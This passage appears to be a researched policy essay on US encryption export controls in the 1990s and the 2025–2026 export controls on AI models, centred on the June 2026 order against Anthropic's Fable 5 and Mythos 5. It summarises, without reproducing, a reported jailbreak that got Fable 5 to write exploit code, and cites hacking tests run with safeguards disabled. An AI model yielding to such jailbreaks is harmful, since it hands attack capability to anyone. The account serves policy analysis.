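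The SAFE Act probably could not have become law that autumn. Hamre said his department would ask the President to veto it, and Diffie and Landau thought no version had the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. McCullagh expected opponents could also block it in the Senate. But the bill does seem to have shaped the administration's plan. Hamre's stated objection was that the government would lose its technical review before export and its reports afterward. The plan kept both and gave companies much of the rest of what the bill offered. After the announcement, members of Congress who wanted freer exports had less reason to fight a veto.

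The litigation is a better explanation for the source code provisions than for the retail ones. Nobody mentioned Bernstein's lawsuit at the September briefing, and the fact sheet left out the kind of publication he was fighting for. Two weeks later the court decided to rehear his case, and over the following months the government loosened the source code terms. Diffie and Landau write that the new rule let the government ask the court to declare the case moot, which put off a possible Supreme Court defeat. The bureau said it wanted to take account of the open-source approach to software development, in which programmers share code freely. Both motives could have contributed. Loosely organized programmers around the world were hard to license, and many of them ignored the rules.

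The official report lists foreign competition as a cause, and it best explains the later step in July 2000. In the January rule, the US government had already promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. Diffie and Landau also point to ECHELON, an American and British surveillance network that a report for the European Parliament described in April 1999. Many Europeans concluded that it existed for commercial spying, and their governments became less willing to follow American encryption policy.

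Other governments' reluctance to adopt key escrow explains less about the 1999 relaxation, because the administration had already dropped the key recovery condition in 1998. It probably mattered more to the 1998 decision, since foreign customers could avoid escrow by buying from a country that did not require it.

Hamre said that in return the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would need a "significant investment" in new tools, some of it in parts of the budget he could not discuss. On the same day, Clinton sent Congress a bill to help the police deal with encryption. The White House's *The Cyberspace Electronic Security Act of 1999* (1999) describes funding of $80 million over four years for an FBI Technical Support Center and protection for police from having to reveal their decryption methods in court. Reno said industry had suggested the center. McCullagh thought the secrecy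 provision might explain why officials had changed their minds.

Congress never passed that bill, and the export rule took effect without it, so the relaxation did not depend on a formal exchange. The classified budget is harder to judge. In *The sins of the 90s* (2024), on the cr.yp.to blog, Daniel Bernstein quotes a 2010 British intelligence presentation saying that the NSA had spent the previous decade on an aggressive effort to break common internet encryption, which matches Hamre's plan. But he also cites an outside estimate that the NSA's budget was about $3.6 billion in 1996, so the agency was already spending heavily before the relaxation. The report's figure of more than $500 million for the Defense Department was for protecting the department's own systems, not for breaking codes.

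Protecting the Defense Department's own communications was a reason in itself to relax the controls. According to Cohen and colleagues, 95 percent of those communications used public circuits or commercial hardware and software. If American companies built weak encryption into ordinary products because of the export rules, the military bought weak products too. Diffie and Landau thought that custom-made alternatives were too expensive and that the department could get stronger commercial products only by loosening the controls. Hamre similarly said that his department was as vulnerable online as anyone. Of the recorded motives, this one comes closest to an official admission that the export rules had weakened the products Americans could buy at home.

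### Strong encryption after 2000

Several American software products gained strong encryption soon after the rule changed, as we would expect if export law had been the main obstacle. Mozilla had most of its missing code within weeks. Browser makers could offer everyone the 128-bit version they had already written for Americans. Microsoft raised Windows 2000 to 128-bit encryption with a free update in 2001, so users no longer had to find a separate package.

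Some open-source projects took longer. Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, had kept encryption programs on servers outside the United States and did not move them into its main collection until 2002. Linux gained a general set of encryption functions late that year. These delays suggest developers wanted to be sure of the new rules before relying on them, though technical work and other priorities also took time.

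Websites were much slower to encrypt their traffic. Banks and shops protected passwords and card numbers, but most other pages were sent unencrypted for more than a decade. In 2010 Facebook had half a billion users and, according to reports Bernstein cites, did not encrypt their connections. Google made encryption the default for Gmail that January. Encrypted pages did not make up half of those loaded by Firefox users until about early 2017, a little over a year after the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates to websites.

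Export law cannot explain that delay, because American companies had been free to use strong encryption at home throughout and could export it to most customers from 2000. In a paper written in August 2000 and later revised, Diffie and Landau called the protected share of the world's communications "minuscule". They blamed the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the need to spend heavily before most people could benefit. They argued that these obstacles weakened the market and so made it more vulnerable to political opposition. On this view, the export controls worked as well as they did partly because few customers demanded encryption.

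After the rules were relaxed, developers fairly quickly strengthened the encryption their products already had, but website owners extended encryption to ordinary traffic very slowly. The quick strengthening supports the National Research Council committee's finding that the rules had weakened products sold to Americans, while the slow spread to ordinary traffic is consistent with its suspicion that many people would have gone without encryption under any law.

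The timing does not show how much the rule affected even key length. The government had loosened the controls in stages since 1996, so some banks and other firms already had strong products before January 2000. Companies had known since September 1999 what was coming and could prepare. RSA's patent also expired in 2000, and Deep Crack would have pushed customers toward longer keys under any rules. Growth in online shopping made encryption more useful, and faster computers made it less of a burden.

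There is also no good comparison group to show how encryption would have spread without American controls, because people in countries with looser rules mostly used American browsers and operating systems. The strongest evidence comes from cases where someone recorded the legal obstacle at the time, as Hecker did for Mozilla, and then removed it when the law changed. The general growth of encryption in the 2000s is much weaker evidence, because several of its causes changed at once.

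### The dispute over what the relaxation led to

In a talk to security researchers on 27 February 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, questioned the usual view among opponents of the controls that 1999 was a victory for privacy. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), a summary by the organizers of the NDSS Symposium, says she warned that an economy built on personal data poses a different threat from the government's control of encryption in the 1990s. In passages that Bernstein quotes in his reply, she argued that the campaign's legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption". Without the relaxation, she said, commerce protected by SSL and corporate databases protected by RSA could not have grown as they did.

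She points to a real limit of encryption. SSL protects a message on its way to a company, but the company can then read, keep and sell it. If strong encryption made customers more willing to send companies personal details, it could have helped those companies build profiles of them.

On the cr.yp.to blog that October, Bernstein replied that the dates do not support her. Amazon's revenue grew about a hundredfold while the controls were in force, from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. He wrote that 95 percent of SSL connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA keys, so weak encryption had not stopped people from shopping online. Companies were also collecting data on consumers long before the relaxation; credit agencies and marketing firms had built computer databases in the 1960s. Facebook's growth without encrypted connections also counted against her account.

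Bernstein also disputed Whittaker's claim that the campaigners had seen the government as the only threat. He quoted a 1993 manifesto by Eric Hughes, a founder of the Cypherpunks, which warned that corporations would not protect privacy out of kindness. He also quoted his own lawyers' first brief, which mentioned high-tech criminals. Bernstein was defending a campaign he had helped lead, but both documents date from the time and anyone can check them.

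His evidence is strong against the claim that online commerce needed the relaxation to exist. It is weaker against the more modest claim that strong encryption helped commerce grow further after 1999, because nobody knows how many customers would have left if thieves had begun breaking 512-bit keys in large numbers. He pointed out that criminals had easier methods, such as exploiting programming errors, and that commerce survived those.

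Bernstein's argument also weakens a claim his own side made in the 1990s. Software companies told Congress that the controls threatened the growth of electronic commerce. If online shops could grow a hundredfold with weak keys, the controls in those years mainly harmed customers' security and did much less harm to the shops' sales.

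## Export law applied to AI models, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put AI models on the Commerce Department's control list for the first time. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it. In June 2026, it issued an order under export law that barred all foreigners from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, including foreigners on Anthropic's staff. It withdrew the order after 18 days.

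### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mostly concerned exports of the chips that train and run AI models. It also created a classification, 4E091, for model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a model. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the classification covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counted toward the total.

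An Nvidia H100, a common chip for AI training, performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second. If 25,000 of them ran at full speed, they would reach the threshold in about a month and a half:

10²⁶ ÷ (25,000 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 4 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 46 days

BIS did not think any existing model had reached the threshold, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

The bureau exempted any model weights that the developer had published. It also exempted closed models built from published weights if the further training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Finally, it exempted every closed model that had taken less computing to train than the largest published one. If a Chinese company had released the weights of a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, American firms could have exported any closed model trained with less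 computing than that without a license.

The rule required a license to export covered weights to any destination. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS would normally have approved applications for 18 places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refused the others. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips, and it exempted some deemed exports. It did not limit training or using models in the United States. Foreigners could still have used American models over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

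Most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements did not apply until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a new rule on chips removed it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Classification 4E091 therefore provides no evidence of how controlling weights would change what American developers build.

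### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend computer systems.

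At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a license for named exports. It can impose the requirement immediately, without a public rulemaking, and does not publish the letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often come before wider public restrictions.

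Bloomberg News saw a copy of Lutnick's directive, and Business Standard carried its report. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports, to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license, but did not say why the models needed one. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

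These rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. A German engineer with a green card could keep using the models, but a German colleague on a temporary work visa could not, even if he had helped build them.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

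The first provision fits the order poorly, because the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), thought the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But they knew of no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the second provision's own procedure. They asked whether other agencies had reviewed the decision and whether the public had received notice, as they said the Act requires.

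Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time. It switched the models off for everyone, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described as the only way to be sure of complying. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, pointed out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location.

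R Street went further and called compliance impossible because of the foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices. That claim is unconvincing, since employers already check whether their staff may work in the United States. The difficulty was determining which customers were American. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also allowed that the full shutdown might have served a political purpose. Even so, a company facing criminal penalties had little reason to guess at its customers' nationality.

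Anthropic's other models stayed available. The foreign users who lost access to the new ones included the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing them at the time.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Company staff and officials then negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He dropped the license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", the chance that they would reach the wrong users. The exemption did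 not cover Fable 5.

At the government's request, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its GPT-5.6 models that day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No one has reported that OpenAI received an export order. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

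Lutnick withdrew the whole license requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations. Reuters saw the withdrawal letter. In it, Lutnick listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models before others found them
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
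- tell the government about malicious activity

Anthropic's own list was more detailed. The company promised government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), share its misuse research before publishing it, give the government a "significant" amount of computing power for testing, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

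Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, to stop the technique that had alarmed officials. The company said the classifier blocked that technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Americans who used Fable 5 after 1 July also got this stricter version.

Nobody has published a penalty for breaking these commitments, and Anthropic describes some of them as voluntary. But the government had shown that it could force the models offline within hours. On 2 June the President had signed an executive order on frontier AI that, according to R Street, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval before release. Lutnick nevertheless required that kind of approval from one company, Anthropic, and four weeks after the order he announced that his department had worked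 with it "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Why the government acted

Both sides agree that a third party reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the report came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it.

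Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. In Anthropic's own later tests, many less capable models found the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. It named eight, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but the claim is specific enough for officials with the same report to check.

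The administration's supporters described a more serious problem and an uncooperative company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export order was a last resort. In his view, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic did not mention a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model in its statements of 12 and 30 June, so the public record does not establish whether it refused one.

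Officials have also been vague about who judged the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the center's findings do not obviously support an emergency order.

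The government's best argument is that the Amazon demonstration, even if it was narrow and not dangerous in itself, might reasonably have made officials doubt the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. A broad jailbreak would have given those abilities to the public. But Anthropic also says that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same reasoning would justify withdrawing any highly capable model on the first report of a gap in its safeguards.

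Other observers suspected retaliation. In February 2026, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. R Street noted that other companies' models responded to the same technique, but those companies did not receive similar orders.

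Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In a separate case, a divided appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither court decided why a different department issued the export order. The quick settlement and the request to OpenAI are some evidence against retaliation, since they suggest that officials were worried about powerful new models generally. However, officials imposed a worldwide order on Anthropic and only made a quiet request to OpenAI, which is some evidence of retaliation.

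### Weights, answers and access

Whether the order was lawful depends on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein separated three possibilities.

| What might be the export | What a foreign customer receives | Whom a control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, because they stay on Anthropic's servers | Foreign employees who handle them | It would not stop customers |
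| The model's answers | Text or code | Foreign users who get controlled information | Lutnick did not identify any such information |
| Use of the running model | Replies to prompts | Every foreign user | BIS had treated remote use of software as a service |

The weights fit export law best, because they are information that someone can copy, and whoever has them has the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. But this would at most have justified barring some of Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein thought even this could backfire, because the people locked out might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. In the longer term, American AI companies would find it much harder to hire foreign talent.

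Some of a model's answers might count as technology under the EAR, which cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Detailed instructions for a controlled cyberattack tool, for example, might qualify even if an AI model wrote them. This theory avoids the argument about access, since the user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not list dangerous kinds of answers or the controlled items they would help someone make. A control on answers would also not restrict most uses of the model, such as summarizing a contract, because export law does not cover what they produce.

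The order seems to rest on the broadest theory, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. The Mayer Brown lawyers listed three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its control if the customer received neither technology nor source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The Harvard essay adds a 2016 BIS rule, under which theoretical access to a technology does not count as receiving it. Someone who types a question to Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

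Commerce would probably answer by pointing to distillation, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which a skilled person works backward from a program's object code to something like its source code. Yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good but not exact, because distillation may be cheaper than reconstructing a large program by hand. The better objection is that distillation takes a great many queries, so it might justify controls on bulk use by suspicious customers but not a license requirement for a Canadian lawyer's single question.

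The EAR also exclude published software, and according to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion because so many people used the models. That argument is difficult because people who used Fable 5 received its answers and could not copy the program. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best defense, which is that using a model does not release it to the user. If that is right, millions of uses do not publish the model either. Lawyers can argue both points in the alternative, but a judge would be unlikely to accept both. The exclusion clearly helps developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and BIS had written it into 4E091.

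Other statutes would not have given the government a much firmer basis. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that law exempts "informational materials" from control, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, sued on 23 June. The company was American, but some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers under the statute, and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in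 the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that he was worried about the precedent set by the export curbs on Anthropic's models and that the government might do the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. The withdrawal left nothing for the court to cancel, and the case ended without a ruling. No judge has decided whether remote use of an AI model is an export.

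The quick withdrawal helped both parties. Anthropic got its products back, and the government avoided defending a new legal theory, which later administrations can still use. Anthropic had little incentive to challenge the theory because it was preparing a stock market listing and was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute.

### Control over services: the bill and the November rule

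In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to American technology. BIS had asked for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Senate had not passed it when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and it was still not law in November.

Rozenshtein and the Mayer Brown lawyers both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. It is fair to infer that the House believed this, and the bureau's support for the bill strengthens that inference. But the bill does not prove that they are right about the law, because Congress sometimes passes a statute to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

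BIS acted without the bill in November 2026, this time on chips. Its rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center abroad that rents more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the full output of about 750 H100 chips.

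The threshold is low. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 750 chips would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that 4E091 used to define an advanced model:

10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4.2 years

A data center that later starts serving restricted companies also needs a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the requirement extends to indirect customers, such as a European firm that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Foreign data centers run by American companies are not exempt. BIS also gave itself the power to send is-informed letters about chips that might end up in such data centers.

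WilmerHale's lawyers read the rule as a claim to regulate a service, contrary to earlier BIS advice that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR. They doubted that the statute supports all of it. The claim is still narrower than the one in the June letter. BIS applied the November requirement to physical goods already on its control list that had left or would leave the United States, and it treats a change in how those goods are used as a new transfer that needs permission. Anthropic's weights had not been sent anywhere, and no control list entry that BIS was enforcing covered them.

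The license applies to exported hardware, so the rule does not appear to affect chips in American data centers, even when they serve Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort by supporters of tighter limits in Congress to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or remote access to them. A business group also called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. The roundup mentions no new export order against a model. BIS keeps is-informed letters confidential, so such an order could exist without public notice, though another one that took a popular model offline would be hard to hide.

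### Access, release and training

The June order restricted who could use two finished models. Neither Anthropic nor the lawyers who analyzed the letter mentioned any limit on training, computing power or research into later models. Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments", an objection about release. Anthropic also trained a new classifier while the order was in force, because restoring access to Fable 5 depended on it in practice, though not formally.

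The order came closest to restraining development by barring Anthropic's foreign staff from using Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. Researchers who wanted to study the models' weaknesses or use them for programming would have lost time, though Anthropic published no estimate of how much. The Mayer Brown lawyers thought that a broad reading of the letter could require licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems inside the United States. BIS has not publicly adopted that reading, but doing so would directly affect training.

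Some American software development suffered because companies such as Legion had built their work around Fable 5. That loss fell on people who use AI models and did not restrain the people who make them. Investors might also put less money into training if they expected the government to withdraw finished models without warning. Eighteen days is too short to detect such a change, and Anthropic, whose latest valuation had exceeded $900 billion, was still preparing to sell shares to the public.

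Officials named training as a target in the November rule, writing that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. American companies can still train models of any size at home without a license from BIS. Anthropic's promise to consult the government about releasing models it has not yet built is the commitment most likely to affect their future work, and neither side has published the terms of that promise.

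## How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Opponents of export controls on AI often cite the encryption controls. They usually argue that software leaves the country whatever the law says because it costs almost nothing to copy, that foreign programmers write equivalents, that American firms lose sales, and that courts and industry eventually force the government to retreat. They conclude that if this happened with encryption, export law cannot restrain frontier AI either.

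Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the controls "failed" as knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software and industry pressure grew. They think open-weight AI models raise the same problem. Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, draws a similar lesson from buying OpenBSD, the free operating system with foreign-written encryption, by post from Sri Lanka, and writes that the controls "only bound American vendors and their overseas customers". Gomes (2026) does not use the encryption precedent, but argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that no single country can contain the copying of published weights. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports.

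### Whether the encryption controls failed

The intelligence agencies only wanted to delay encryption, so the controls could succeed without stopping it. The 40-bit limit on mass-market software lasted more than six years, and Lotus, which opposed the controls, conceded that they had had some success. The controls probably delayed encryption, but low interest in security also slowed it, so nobody can say by how much.

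The encryption controls also had weak support from allies. During the Cold War, COCOM, a group of Western governments, coordinated limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. In the 1990s, by contrast, Canada let anyone export free encryption software, and when the European Union freed most of its own encryption trade in 2000, the United States matched it within weeks. This suggests controls last longer when other suppliers join them, though it does not show how well COCOM worked.

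Weeraman's summary omits the effect most relevant to restraining development at home. The controls also limited what Americans could buy, because firms that wanted to sell one product everywhere built it to pass export review. The precedent is therefore less reassuring to opponents of control than the usual account suggests, although the controls did not stop American programmers from writing strong encryption.

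### Copies, chips and researchers

PGP spread worldwide after two friends of its author posted it online. The weights of a closed AI model stay on the developer's servers, and customers receive only its answers. Reddie draws the same contrast between advanced models and software that people can download and copy. On this point, the comparison holds for open-weight models but not for closed ones, unless someone steals the weights.

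The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist", and that a cloud service has no warehouse to inspect or serial numbers to track. The June order is evidence against this, because Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint. The company cut off every user in the world within hours, though it could not tell foreign customers from American ones. R Street's stronger argument is that an American could forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

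Foreign equivalents of frontier models are also much harder to build than foreign encryption software was. Eric Young wrote the Australian encryption library SSLeay largely by himself. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the 100,000-chip cluster typical of frontier training in 2026 costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. According to data cited by Gomes, about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and about 15 percent is in China. Smuggling has not closed that gap. In December 2025 the Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in advanced Nvidia chips, which is 3 to 5 percent of the price of one 100,000-chip cluster.

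China still produces strong models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights that month. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the model's hacking ability, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into the ability to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
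| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on. The comparison also covers only hacking, where Kimi K3 trailed by more than it did in general ability.

These scores compare models on one date and do not give the lag in months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that supports a rough estimate. Better training methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose that a follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power and relies on better methods alone. It needs two halvings to catch up with the leader's current model:

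2 × 8 months = 16 months

A hypothetical follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs about 27 months to catch up. Real followers can be faster, because they also buy more chips and may train on the leading model's answers. If Anthropic was right that eight other models, one of them Chinese, had the skill that alarmed officials in June, there was no lag for that skill. In encryption, the Australians who added SSL to Netscape's published browser code had a first version working in two days.

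The second premise therefore becomes true of AI only after a delay, and the intelligence agencies wanted delay in the 1990s. If models keep improving quickly, a control that delayed a rival by a year would be worth much more in AI than it was in encryption.

Both industries relied on foreign researchers, but AI companies probably have more to lose from restrictions. Rozenshtein calls foreign talent "key to AI's development". Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford's AI Index, write that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. A new restriction would come on top of that decline.

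### A divided industry

In the 1990s the software industry was fairly united against the controls, and civil liberties groups and many members of Congress supported it. AI companies, by contrast, disagree about whether there should be controls at all. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" to look for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That month Amodei also argued that the government should be able to block a model if such testing showed it to be unacceptably dangerous, as long as the law guarded against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

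The companies split again in July, after reports that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials in favor of keeping access to the models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others published a joint statement defending open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic did not initially sign it, and that week they were urging officials in Washington to take a harder line on Chinese models.

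Because the AI industry is divided, it is less likely to force the government to retreat than the industry was in the 1990s. Some developers of closed models would gain from limits on open ones, and a company that already favors testing has less reason to fight a testing requirement. But the government is also divided. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on chips abroad and directed its release. WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

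The third premise, that American firms bear the cost, is hard to test because the order lasted only 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the threat of denial is enough to drive customers away. They point to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded its civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems for a combined tens of billions of dollars. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The GPS example shows that allies will pay for independence, but frontier AI requires them to rebuild the product each year at ever greater cost, which satellite navigation did not.

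### Training

Export law applies to training only when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner. If Americans train a model on chips in Texas and keep the weights there, they export nothing. The encryption rules of the 1990s also left purely domestic development unrestricted.

Export controls could still discourage training indirectly by removing foreign customers. Suppose that a model would earn a profit *D* at home and *F* abroad, before the cost *C* of training it. Without controls, the lab trains the model if

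*D* + *F* > *C*

If the government closes every foreign market, the lab trains it only if

*D* > *C*

The control therefore stops only models that need foreign sales to recover their training cost. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that each frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion to train in late 2027. If a model costs $3 billion and half its profit comes from abroad, the control stops it only if the lab expects a total profit, before training costs, of between $3 billion and $6 billion. A lab that expects more will go ahead, as will one that wants the model for its own research, since it does not need customers.

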